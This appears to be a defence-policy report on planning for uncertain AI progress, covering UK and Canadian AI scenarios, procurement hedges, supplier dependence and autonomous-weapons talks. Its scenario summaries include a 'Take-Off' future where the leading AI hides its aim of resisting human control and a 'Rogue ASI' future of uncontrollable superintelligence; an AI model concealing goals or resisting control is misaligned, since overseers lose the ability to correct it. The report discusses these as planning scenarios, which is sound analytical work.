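The ministry also drew up "big questions" from its analysis. Most concern climate policy, trade and world politics, including whether China will overtake the United States and whether democracy has a future. The technology questions are how far the physical and virtual worlds will merge, how people will adapt, and whether the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling about every two years (Moore's Law).

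None of the questions mentions AI, and Moore's Law is a poor substitute because AI also improves through better algorithms and companies buying more chips. It could advance rapidly even if each new chip were only slightly better than the last. A more useful question for planners would have been whether AI will come to do most intellectual work before 2055 and, if so, who will control it.

### How FOEs 2040 sorts its findings

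In FOEs 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence sorted its findings from the five pathways into three groups, which it calls bets.

- **Good bets** appear in all five futures, so force designers should address them directly. One is that AI will become a core part of military decision-making.
- **Probable bets** appear in many of the futures, and force designers would be prudent to address them. One is that AI and bioengineering will together overcome human limitations.
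- **"High impact, low probability" bets** are unlikely in the ministry's view but would have profound consequences. Planners should either prepare for them or knowingly accept the risk. The six in this group include general war in space, megacities that become military powers, and superintelligence.

The last of these is, in full, "Artificial super intelligence replaces artificial general intelligence and is differentially adopted". For this to come true, AGI has to exist, superintelligence has to replace it, and some countries or organisations have to adopt superintelligence sooner than others. If a planner puts the chances of these steps at 60, 40 and 90 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole statement has a probability of about 22 per cent. That could reasonably count as low, even though the planner thinks AGI is more likely than not.

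None of the three groups includes the arrival of AGI. A force designer who turned straight to the key findings would therefore find no advice there on AGI, which has to come before superintelligence and could disrupt defence plans by itself.

### Whether five political futures can give a probability

The ministry identified good and probable bets by how often they recurred across the pathways, but it chose the third group by how likely each development seemed. It gives no figures for these judgements and does not explain how it reached them.

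Checking which problems recur across the five futures helps show whether a plan depends on one version of world politics. A force that can deal with a problem found in all five will be useful whichever one arrives. But the number of futures in which a development appears does not measure its probability, because the ministry chose them to cover a range of possibilities and gave them no weights. A development found in one of the five cannot be assumed to have a 20 per cent chance of happening.

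A fairly likely development could even be missing from every scenario. The overall probability of superintelligence is the average of its probabilities in the different pathways, weighted by how likely each pathway is. Suppose the five pathways cover every possibility and superintelligence has a 40 per cent chance in each. Its overall chance is then 40 per cent, however likely each pathway is. But a writer who described only the most likely course of events in each pathway would leave superintelligence out of all five scenarios.

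The ministry's rating may still be right, but it needs support from evidence about AI, such as measured progress and the forecasts of people who study it. Some of those forecasters think superintelligence by 2040 is much more likely than "low probability" suggests.

### Scenarios built around AI

Another part of the UK government, the Government Office for Science, has written scenarios in which AI itself varies. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, produced with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. Ministry of Defence officials took part in the workshops. The five scenarios replace a set that the office drew up in 2023 and published in 2025.

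For the 2023 set, the office chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Staff removed the self-contradictory combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, staff worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

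The 2026 version has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, and one scenario that goes fairly well.

- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current designs. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work. Humans stay in the loop for most military uses, and cyber defences generally keep up with attacks.
- **Open Frontier:** War and trade disruption limit the supply of chips and slow progress. Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and Chinese systems become the standard outside the United States and Europe. AI runs cyberattacks that last for weeks, and armed forces select targets in seconds.
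- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of the work of a person with a computer, but employers keep people involved and the economy booms. Allies agree on safety standards and on keeping humans in the loop for most military uses, though they struggle to confirm that other countries comply.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI has the same abilities, but employers use it to replace staff, and unemployment reaches the level of a recession. Two American companies supply most of the leading systems. Countries such as the UK depend on foreign AI for defence, and their access may depend on their political alignment.
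- **Take-Off:** From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual work. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, and close allies get limited access months later. The leading system hides its aim of resisting human control. Even a small lead could let one country disable another's defences through cyberattacks.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
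|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score means more of the thing named, so a 5 for security means AI stays under control and misuse is less frequent and less severe. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI but very different effects on jobs and cooperation. Even a planner who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would not know whether the UK could rely on access to it.

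The scores also illustrate why political pathways are a poor guide to the pace of AI. Three scenarios have poor global cooperation, and their capability scores are 1, 3 and 5. Conflict slows AI in Open Frontier by disrupting the chip supply, while rivalry between the United States and China encourages both to move faster in Take-Off. A future like the fourth pathway in GST 7, with competition, decoupling and conflict, could therefore have either slow or very fast AI progress.

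### Where the AI scenarios are already dated

Scenarios for a technology that changes this quickly need checking against current evidence every few months. In both of the slow scenarios, AI in 2030 still has limited ability to produce new insights, but by late 2026 it was already producing original mathematics. The limit may still hold in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly, and updated scenarios should distinguish those fields from the rest.

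In the two middle scenarios, AI completes tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 170 hours, just under four doublings from the 12-hour software tasks of February 2026. Those doublings would take until mid-2027 at four months each, or until spring 2028 at seven. The "continued progress" scenarios are therefore fairly conservative for software at a 50 per cent success rate, but more demanding for ordinary office work, where AI has lagged well behind its test results.

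The office's range is also narrower at the low end than it appears from the scores. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, so no scenario has progress stopping almost at once. Leaving that out is defensible for 2030, but a plan that runs to 2055 should probably include a long stall, if only to find out which projects would fail without better AI.

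The office also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that calculation cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. Nobody can derive the odds of Take-Off from past data, but planners who have to divide a budget will use some set of odds anyway, even if they never write it down. They can assign rough probabilities to the three rates of AI progress, say who chose them and revise them as evidence arrives, without assigning any to the detailed stories.

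Another international set, the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, has four scenarios for how AI progress might continue or slow.

### Scenarios chosen for national security

A Canadian set of scenarios is aimed more directly at security than the Government Office for Science's, which was written for every department. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop for about thirty people, including intelligence officials and AI researchers. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, builds its scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI progresses (five rates), whether people can control the systems, and whether many organisations, two or one will lead. These give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota picked five.

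| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but more reliable and very widely used | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI and mostly controllable | Countries adopt AI too slowly and fall behind, or too fast and lose control of decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Catastrophic war between their owners |
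| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Permanent rule by whoever controls it |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction |

Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, which would make it a probable bet under the FOEs 2040 test of recurrence. But that count depends on who chose the scenarios and why, which is a further reason not to treat recurrence as probability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately picked extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but they included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and governments are counting on it.

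Scenarios like these are better for testing whether a good bet is safe. In FOEs 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence treats as a good bet that technological superiority will be hard to maintain, but in the Hyperpower scenario the leader uses its superintelligence to hold back its rivals and stays ahead indefinitely. Another good bet is that states will probably remain the principal actors, but in one version of Hypercompetition five private companies control the superintelligences and gain effective control of governments and their armed forces. Both good bets hold across a range of political futures but fail in some AI futures, so a force designer should not treat them as settled.

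Some workshop participants also thought that, even before superintelligence exists, a country might attack a rival, perhaps with nuclear weapons, to stop it from gaining an unbeatable lead. Such an attack would depend on what leaders believed about the rival's AI, and a false belief would be enough to start the war. Defence planners can therefore study this possibility without deciding whether superintelligence is feasible.

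Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that governments should prepare for AGI and superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years were only 5 per cent, because the consequences would be so large. This standard is stricter than that of FOEs 2040, which lets planners accept the risk of a low-probability event. Their argument is persuasive for cheap precautions that would probably work, but weaker for expensive ones, because a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any spending.

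Their less extreme scenarios become outdated quickly too. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 can complete coding and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days. The best public model was already close to that for coding in February 2026.

### Combining political and AI futures

A defence study needs scenarios for both AI progress and international relations, because the value of an AI-equipped force depends on its allies and enemies. The simplest method is to combine each of the five pathways in GST 7 with each of the three rates of AI progress used by the Government Office for Science (slower, continued and sharply faster), which gives fifteen combinations. Staff can remove any that are internally inconsistent, as the office did with its first set, then keep four or five that would strain the force in different ways.

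The fourth pathway, a world of conflict and broken trade, shows why it is worth combining the pathways with different speeds of AI progress. If progress is slow, large stocks of ammunition and factories at home would be valuable. If it is very fast, the outcome might depend on access to American models and on whether British networks could survive the first day of a cyberattack. A study with only one version of the pathway would prepare the force for only one of these problems.

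Departments can also adapt an existing set of scenarios to their own work. The Government Office for Science describes how the health department used three of its scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and assumed that AI would be highly capable. This let officials concentrate on how the health service would use AI and who would supply it, but it also meant they did not test their plans against disappointing progress. That would be a serious gap for a defence ministry, because a force that had cut its crews in expectation of better automation could not replace them quickly if the automation did not improve.

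Vivid detail can mislead the people who use scenarios. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The added cause made the story easier to believe. A detailed account of Take-Off, with its leaked memo and deceptive AI, could have the same effect on ministers, so staff should ask for probabilities before they hand out the detailed scenarios.

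## Turning the analysis into force and investment decisions

A scenario such as "AI may advance quickly" is too broad to write into a contract, so officials have to turn it into increasingly specific statements before they can buy anything. At each stage, they can lose the uncertainty that the scenario was meant to preserve.

### From a trend to a purchase

Suppose a navy starts from the trend toward cheaper drones that need less human control. It could take that trend through five steps.

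1. **Planning assumption.** Staff write down something definite enough to be wrong: by 2035, an opponent can send 200 drones at a warship at once, and jamming will not stop them.
2. **Force test.** They try the planned fleet against that assumption in a wargame or simulation, once for each AI future. A destroyer with 48 missiles, four-fifths of which hit, destroys 38 drones and has no missiles left for the other 162.
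3. **Requirement.** They state the effect they need, such as stopping 200 drones in ten minutes at a cost the navy can sustain.
4. **Budget.** Ministers and officials find the money, usually by cancelling or delaying something else.
5. **Review.** They decide what date or event would reopen the question.

Offices can drop the conditions on a planning assumption as they pass it along, as happened with the claim about AI doubling every four months. Staff also write poor requirements when they name a product instead of an effect. If a missile costs £1 million and a drone £20,000, the destroyer in this example spends £48 million to destroy £760,000 worth of drones. A requirement for "more missiles" would worsen that imbalance and exclude guns and lasers.

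The UK armed forces already have a similar problem. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the Royal Air Force has quickly fitted its Typhoon fighters with a guided weapon that shoots down drones at a fraction of the usual cost. The navy's Type 45 destroyers are to have laser weapons from 2027.

The UK Ministry of Defence offers FOEs 2040 as a source for force design and a way to test assumptions outside the planned testing cycles. The Chief of the Defence Staff now has authority over the design of the whole force, and a new organisation under a National Armaments Director does the buying. Many good requirements fail at the budget stage. By the government's own count, 47 of 49 major defence projects were late or over budget when it took office in 2024. Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* cites an estimate by the National Audit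 Office, the public spending watchdog, that the equipment the ministry wanted would cost £16.9 billion more than it had available.

### Hulls for decades and software for months

The main difficulty in buying for an AI future is that military equipment stays in service for decades, while leading AI models go out of date within months. The ministry plans to keep Typhoon flying into the 2040s, and its new frigates will serve even longer.

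*The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), led by three outsiders for the UK Ministry of Defence, called for procurement "measured in months, not years". The government accepted all 62 of its recommendations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Changing Face of UK Defence and Security*, lists the review's targets for signing contracts: two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades to them, and three months for commercial technology that the forces can use quickly. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), a team member explained that a system created to buy aircraft carriers does not work for software or drones, but conceded that three months was a challenging target.

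Even if the ministry meets these targets, it will buy platforms much more slowly than companies release AI models. If a company releases a new leading model every four months, it will release six in the two years the ministry takes to agree a platform contract, and the platform will still have to be built. The ministry introduced its new purchasing system in April 2026, and officials have chosen at least one of the faster routes for more than 300 procurements. That shows they like the new routes, but the count doesn't measure how much time the routes save.

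Another reform could have the opposite effect. In its *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025* (2025), the ministry promised industry a five-year forecast of planned purchases. Such a forecast helps a shipyard decide how many welders to train. A similar forecast for AI would be mostly guesswork after the first year, and a supplier that had relied on it to invest would have good reason to resist changes.

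An old platform, such as a ship, can still be useful because its range and hull strength hardly depend on AI. Its computers, data links and electrical supply age much faster, as do its designers' assumptions about how many people it needs on board. Most practical responses therefore try to separate the parts that age quickly from the rest.

### Designing equipment that can change

With replaceable software and open interfaces, the parts of a system exchange data in a published format, so a buyer can replace one part without rebuilding the others. Suppose engineers connect each of a ship's ten systems directly to every other. There are then 45 connections, and replacing the radar software means rechecking nine of them. If all ten systems use one common standard instead, there are ten connections and engineers recheck one, although they still need to test how the whole ship behaves.

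The American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has made this compulsory for AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it ordered programme managers to publish enough about their interfaces for other companies to connect new components "without prime contractor support" (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that people generally expect open architectures to favour start-ups and speed up innovation. The leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence made a much weaker commitment in their June 2026 letter to everyone in defence, saying they would "look to create" a similar model.

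Open interfaces have limits. A standard written in 2026 might cover the position of each target but not the raw sensor data that a later AI model could learn from. A shared connection also gives an attacker who breaks into one system a route to the rest. The company that built the platform may still own the designs, so the buyer has to secure the right to modify the platform before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

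New software often needs new hardware. AI computers and lasers use a lot of electricity, so a ship without spare generating capacity can't run them, even if its interfaces are open. The UK's new Type 26 frigates have mission bays, large spaces that the navy can refit for different equipment, and the ministry expects these to make rapid upgrades easier.

Spare power and space on a ship are a **hedge**, a modest investment made now so that a plan still works if an unlikely future occurs. Whether it is worth buying depends on its price, the cost of doing without it and the chance of needing it. Suppose larger generators and empty compartments cost £40 million when the ship is built, or £150 million in a refit fifteen years later. The hedge pays if the chance of needing it is above 40/150, or about 27 per cent. If the ministry discounts future costs at 3.5 per cent a year, the refit's cost is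 equivalent to about £90 million today, and the threshold rises to about 45 per cent.

That calculation leaves out the year or more that the ship would spend in dock, possibly during the crisis that made the upgrade urgent. It should include a monetary value for that lost availability, because otherwise accountants can easily reject a hedge that commanders would think worth the money.

New Zealand's defence ministry described the same change in general terms in November 2025, in a draft of the long-term briefing that the law requires every three years (New Zealand Ministry of Defence, 2025, *Consultation on the Ministry of Defence's Draft Long-term Insights Briefing*). The draft covers technology beyond 2035, and one of its three main conclusions is that defence should move from software that supports hardware to hardware that supports software. On that view, a patrol aircraft is mainly a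 carrier for sensors and programs that will change many times during the aircraft's life.

The draft deliberately recommends no purchases, so it stops before the requirement stage. But the ministry calls modern command and sensor systems "non-negotiable" for forces that want to keep working with partners. This is awkward for a small country, because its larger allies will mostly determine how fast it has to upgrade.

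### Cheap systems with short lives

A force can also avoid ageing equipment by buying things it does not expect to keep. If a drone costs little and becomes obsolete in two years, the buyer needs a design that is good enough for now and a factory that can switch to the next one. It should also buy in small batches, because a force that buys 15,000 drones at once to last three years may find after six months that jamming has made most of them useless.

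The British Army now plans for three kinds of equipment: crewed systems that should survive, drones that it expects to lose after several missions, and single-use weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence has set aside £400 million over four years for cheap, expendable systems for the army, marines and special forces. If they cost £2,000 each on average, the money would buy 200,000. Ukraine uses about that many drones in a month, according to LBC's *Drone-building blitz as Starmer pledges £5bn for flying robots in defence plan*.

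Far more money goes to equipment with a long life. The plan has £8.6 billion for a new fighter that the UK is developing with Italy and Japan, and £300 million for the autonomous jets that would fly with existing and future fighters. A large share of the combat aircraft budget therefore depends on guesses about air warfare in the 2040s and beyond. The ratio of 29 to 1 does not by itself prove that the ministry has the balance wrong, because fighters cost much more to develop than drones.

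In the boldest change, the navy has dropped its planned Type 83 destroyer and intends to replace the Type 45 with uncrewed ships that carry missiles or radars and a crewed ship that controls them. The ministry called the old plan "both unaffordable and not what the modern threat demands", so AI was not the only reason. The navy hopes to have a prototype uncrewed missile ship by 2030, and the Type 45s start to retire in 2035. If autonomy at sea improves slowly, the navy will have about five years to find another way to defend its carriers against air attack.

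### How a probability label can decide a purchase

The three approaches suit different futures. In the invented example below, a ministry can afford only one of them, and its staff have scored how useful each would be if AI progress is slow, steady or rapid.

| Option | Slow AI | Steady AI | Rapid AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-design platform | 100 | 60 | 10 | 85 |
| Upgradable platform | 90 | 85 | 50 | 45 |
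| Cheap autonomous mass | 40 | 75 | 95 | 60 |

Regret is the difference between an option's score in a given future and the score of the best option in that future. In the rapid future, the best option scores 95 and the fixed platform scores 10, so the fixed platform's regret is 85. A cautious planner finds the largest regret for each option and picks the option where it is smallest. Here the planner would pick the upgradable platform, whose largest regret is 45. This method appeals to people who distrust probabilities because it doesn't use them.

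Someone willing to use probabilities might choose differently. Let p be the chance of rapid AI, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected values, which are the average scores weighted by probability, are then:

Upgradable platform: 87.5 − 37.5p

Cheap autonomous mass: 57.5 + 37.5p

The upgradable platform and autonomous mass have equal expected value when p is 0.4. The upgradable platform has the highest expected value when p is lower and autonomous mass does when p is higher, so the fixed platform never ranks first on this measure.

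The choice of platform can therefore depend on how officials interpret a probability label. If an analyst calls rapid AI "low probability" and a budget official takes that to mean 10 per cent, the upgradable platform wins 84 points to 61. The AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That event differs slightly from the rapid future in the example, but a planner who used that range would find the threshold inside it. FOEs 2040 gives no figure, so two officials could interpret it differently and buy different forces.

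The scores matter as much as the probabilities. The upgradable platform scores 50 in the rapid future only if somebody pays for the upgrades and installs them in time. If that score fell below 35, the platform's largest regret would exceed 60, and a cautious planner would choose autonomous mass instead. Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology in peacetime, so staff should test that score before they debate p.

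The ministry might also divide its money among the options. If the value of each option rises in proportion to spending, a force with about 63 per cent upgradable platforms and 37 per cent autonomous mass has a largest regret of about 28, well below that of any single option. In practice value is not proportional to spending, because half a ship is useless and a few drones may be worth much less than their share of a swarm. Still, a mixture is often the best answer to this kind of uncertainty, and the British plan for a fleet of crewed and uncrewed ships is one example.

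### Signposts with triggers

A planner who can't settle the probability today can arrange to revisit it. A **signpost** is an observable event, agreed in advance, that shows which future is arriving and triggers a review of the plan. It needs a measurement, a threshold, and a named person who has to act when the measurement passes the threshold. These are examples of what a defence ministry could use:

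| What staff watch | Trigger | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | One working week | The head of cyber defence reviews staffing and how fast the forces install patches |
| Foreign military exercises | One operator controls 50 drones despite jamming | The navy brings forward its purchase of close-range defences |
| Access to AI models in use | A supplier or government cuts off a model for 30 days | Units move to the second supplier |
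| The ministry's own tests of AI on military tasks | No improvement for 18 months | Personnel chiefs stop cutting crews in expectation of automation |

The last trigger matters because most lists of warning signs only cover faster progress.

Each trigger also has to come early enough for the ministry to respond. Suppose AI would change how many planners a headquarters needs once it can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 170 hours. The table shows the task length at which officials would have to start work to have a contract in place by then.

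| Time to agree a contract | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2.7 hours | 16 hours |
| One year | 21 hours | 52 hours |
| Three months | 101 hours | 126 hours |

The best public model had already reached 12-hour software tasks by February 2026, so if progress is fast and a contract takes two years to sign, the trigger point had passed before anyone could have set it. A ministry that needs two years to sign a contract can't wait for clear signs of rapid AI progress and has to buy hedges in advance, while one that can sign in three months has time to watch for those signs. This is probably the best argument for faster purchasing.

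### Money without a named purpose

The UK has hedged on a much larger scale. The Defence Investment Plan covers £298 billion of spending over the four years to 2030 in some detail. For 2030 to 2035, the Ministry of Defence has for the first time left some spending unallocated, because it expects to buy technology that nobody has invented yet. It will also raise its central contingency from 1.2 per cent of the budget in 2026/27 to at least 5 per cent by 2035.

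This is a sensible response to fast-moving technology, but the ministry has less freedom to move the money than it might seem. It has already promised at least £70 billion to the air domain, £36 billion to land, £32 billion to maritime and £17 billion to digital systems for those five years. If AI made software far more valuable than aircraft, a minister would have to take money from a service that was expecting it. The contingency is meant to help cover inflation and overruns, and judging by past projects, these will use up much of it.

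Critics attribute the flexibility to a shortage of money. Airforce Technology's *In data* notes that the government said it would try to plan for a decade but gave clarity for only four years. LBC reported that the ministry secured about £14.5 billion extra, although officials had said it needed £28 billion, and that John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary because he thought the funding inadequate. In Shephard Media's *Nuclear costs crowd out key defence priorities in UK investment plan*, the leaders of the 2025 review criticise gaps in the equipment plan and slow purchasing. An unallocated budget can be a hedge or a way to put off painful choices, and outsiders can't tell which until the ministry starts spending it.

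The ministry will report to Parliament on the plan every year, starting by July 2027. Annual reviews are useful, but they follow the parliamentary calendar rather than developments in AI, and the length of tasks AI can do could double two or three times between reports. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* similarly criticised the 2025 review for lacking hard targets.

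The ministry does have one target, a promise to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on novel technology. It forecasts 12 per cent in 2026/27, rising to 16 per cent in 2029/30. Over the four years, however, the largest category in its table is "Other", at £3.9 billion, slightly ahead of AI and autonomy at £3.6 billion. Without "Other", the share in 2026/27 would be about 7 per cent. The category may well include novel work, such as quantum technology, but a target that depends on it is a poor measure of how fast the forces are adopting AI.

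### Data, skills and testing

AI models are of little use to a force that can't give them its data. Military records often sit in separate systems, at different levels of secrecy, and their owners have more reason to refuse access than to grant it. In its June letter, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to speed up work on a "data mesh", in which each part of defence keeps its own data but lets others find and use it. The Department of War was more forceful, giving its components 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data. Any office that refuses a request from the department's chief AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.

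More sharing also lets a spy or a faulty AI agent reach more information at once. A ministry that connects its personnel, financial and office records, as the British letter proposes, needs to control what each agent can read as carefully as what each person can read.

The letter's actions on skills mostly aim to widen access to AI. The ministry wants all staff to use AI and take existing training within a year, aims to give as many as possible a safe place to experiment, and will include AI in every major exercise. It also promised to describe the mix of people it will need as automation grows, with career paths and incentives to keep specialists. This promise matters most for the long term, because automation can reduce the total number of posts while increasing the number of technical ones. The letter sets few deadlines, and Healey, its most senior signatory, left office later that month.

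The letter also introduced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, known as Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. It works in sprints of six to nine months on four problems: combining intelligence, understanding radio and radar signals despite enemy jamming, automating planning, and controlling swarms of uncrewed systems. Its protected budget is £100 million over four years, which is about £6 million a year for each problem and 0.03 per cent of planned defence spending. The ministry spends much more on AI within other programmes, so the taskforce is best understood as a way to try things quickly. Its success will depend on whether larger programmes pay for what works.

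The British and American approaches differ most on testing. The Department of War wants to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release and has made this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials must remove, and a monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in law. Its strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

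Armed forces have good reason to approve AI models quickly. If AI abilities double every four months, a force that takes a year to approve each model will always use one three doublings behind, and an opponent who takes a month will have much better tools. A month of checks is probably enough for models that draft reports or search manuals.

Thirty days is not long enough to test every use of AI. A one-in-10,000 standard for disastrous errors requires 30,000 trials, so testers would need 1,000 realistic cases a day. That is feasible for radar tracks in a simulator but impossible for advice about whether to retaliate. The UK ministry aims to work with the AI Security Institute on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task", but the same limit would rule this out for some tasks.

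A better rule would tie the length of testing to the harm a mistake could do. Testers can prepare cases before a new model comes out and keep some of them secret, so developers can't train on them. They can also run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without letting it act, and look at the decisions where the two differ. Units should be able to return to the old version within hours. None of this needs to slow low-risk uses, and it would let a force replace models often without trusting each one from the first day.

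The Department of War also plans to base future funding mainly on measures of how much people use each AI system and how much it helps the mission. Use is far easier to measure than benefit to the mission, so an office tool that thousands of people open every day could easily outscore a system that detects a rare kind of attack.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Only a few companies, most of them American, make the most capable AI models. In FOEs 2040 the UK Ministry of Defence warned that states which depend on technology monopolies could lose their competitive advantage and their confidence that data is secure. It added that suppliers might withdraw a service, attach conditions to it or misuse it. One of the actions in the June letter is to work with the US government to get access to leading American models, which shows how dependent the UK already is.

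By then a dispute had broken out in Washington over conditions on the use of AI. The January strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In February the department clashed with Anthropic. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

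The courts disagreed. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the declaration while it considered the case, although a judge in California had blocked a broader government ban on the company's technology (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three appeal judges seemed doubtful about Anthropic's case at a hearing in May. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in another court, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI (Fortune, 2026).

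After that ruling, Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation, made under a different law, in the Washington court. In the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Emil Michael, a senior official, says the designation still applies to the department and its suppliers.

The department can reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations go ahead, and that a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker might object halfway through a campaign. A supplier can reply that it knows best where its system is unreliable, and that the law may not yet cover what the system makes possible. Planners have to prepare for the result of this dispute, whoever is right. FOEs 2040 describes suppliers who withdraw or set conditions. In this case the supplier set conditions and the customer then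 tried to shut it out. A unit that has built its work around the model faces much the same problem as if the supplier had withdrawn.

A decision in Washington could also deprive an ally of a model that its own government was happy with. A British company that sells to both the British and American defence ministries might have to drop a supplier to keep its American contracts, even if the UK had no objection.

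A second supplier reduces the risk of losing access, but the reduction is smaller if the same event could remove both. If each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in any year, a force that relies on one of them has a 40 per cent chance of losing access at least once in ten years. If the failures are independent and last less than a year, the chance of losing both in the same year is about 2.5 per cent over the decade. Two American companies are not independent, because they answer to the same government and one change in its export policy could remove both.

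A ministry can reduce that shared risk by running a model, even a weaker one, on its own computers, since nobody can switch it off from abroad. It can also negotiate the right to keep using an installed version for a year after a contract ends. The model might be three doublings out of date by then, but a year is long enough to test and install a replacement.

The cheapest way for a ministry to check how much it depends on its main AI model is to practise working without it. Once a year, a headquarters could switch the model off without warning in the middle of an exercise and continue with the backup. If the staff can't finish the plan, the ministry still has time to reduce its dependence.

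## Policy questions that planners must put to governments

Exercises can prepare a headquarters to work without a supplier's model, but they cannot settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over fully autonomous weapons. Capability developers need to know what limits apply to AI before they write a requirement. Only ministers can set those limits, and some are of little use unless several governments accept them.

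### Which attacks a person must decide

An autonomous weapon, once activated, chooses and attacks targets by itself. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The radar-hunting Harpy of the 1990s was autonomous in this sense without modern AI, while a drone whose pilot picks every target is not. Governments have to decide which targets a machine may choose, in what places and for how long.

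The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries want binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose that approach. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons. Among other features, these are weapons that nobody could switch off after launch. The ban would change little because few armies would want such weapons.

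Supporters of binding rules start from existing law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. That gain depends on the commander's plan and can vanish within an hour. A bridge may be worth destroying while enemy tanks are approaching it but not after they have crossed, even though it looks the same to a sensor. The UN human rights office also fears that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals will acquire them.

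Opponents of new rules can reply that existing law already covers these weapons and that nobody could check compliance. A drone that needs approval for each attack and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting. In Ukraine, much of a drone's value lies in finishing the attack after jamming has cut the link, so a side that obeyed a ban would lose more drones for fewer hits. This objection is serious, although states have accepted unverifiable rules before. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has largely held without an inspection system, probably because armies had little need for such lasers, but they need drones much more.

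The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that decides by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

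The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Russia reportedly dragged out the Geneva talks. Ukraine has more reason than most states to want autonomous weapons, but it was among those that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying a *Guardian* report.

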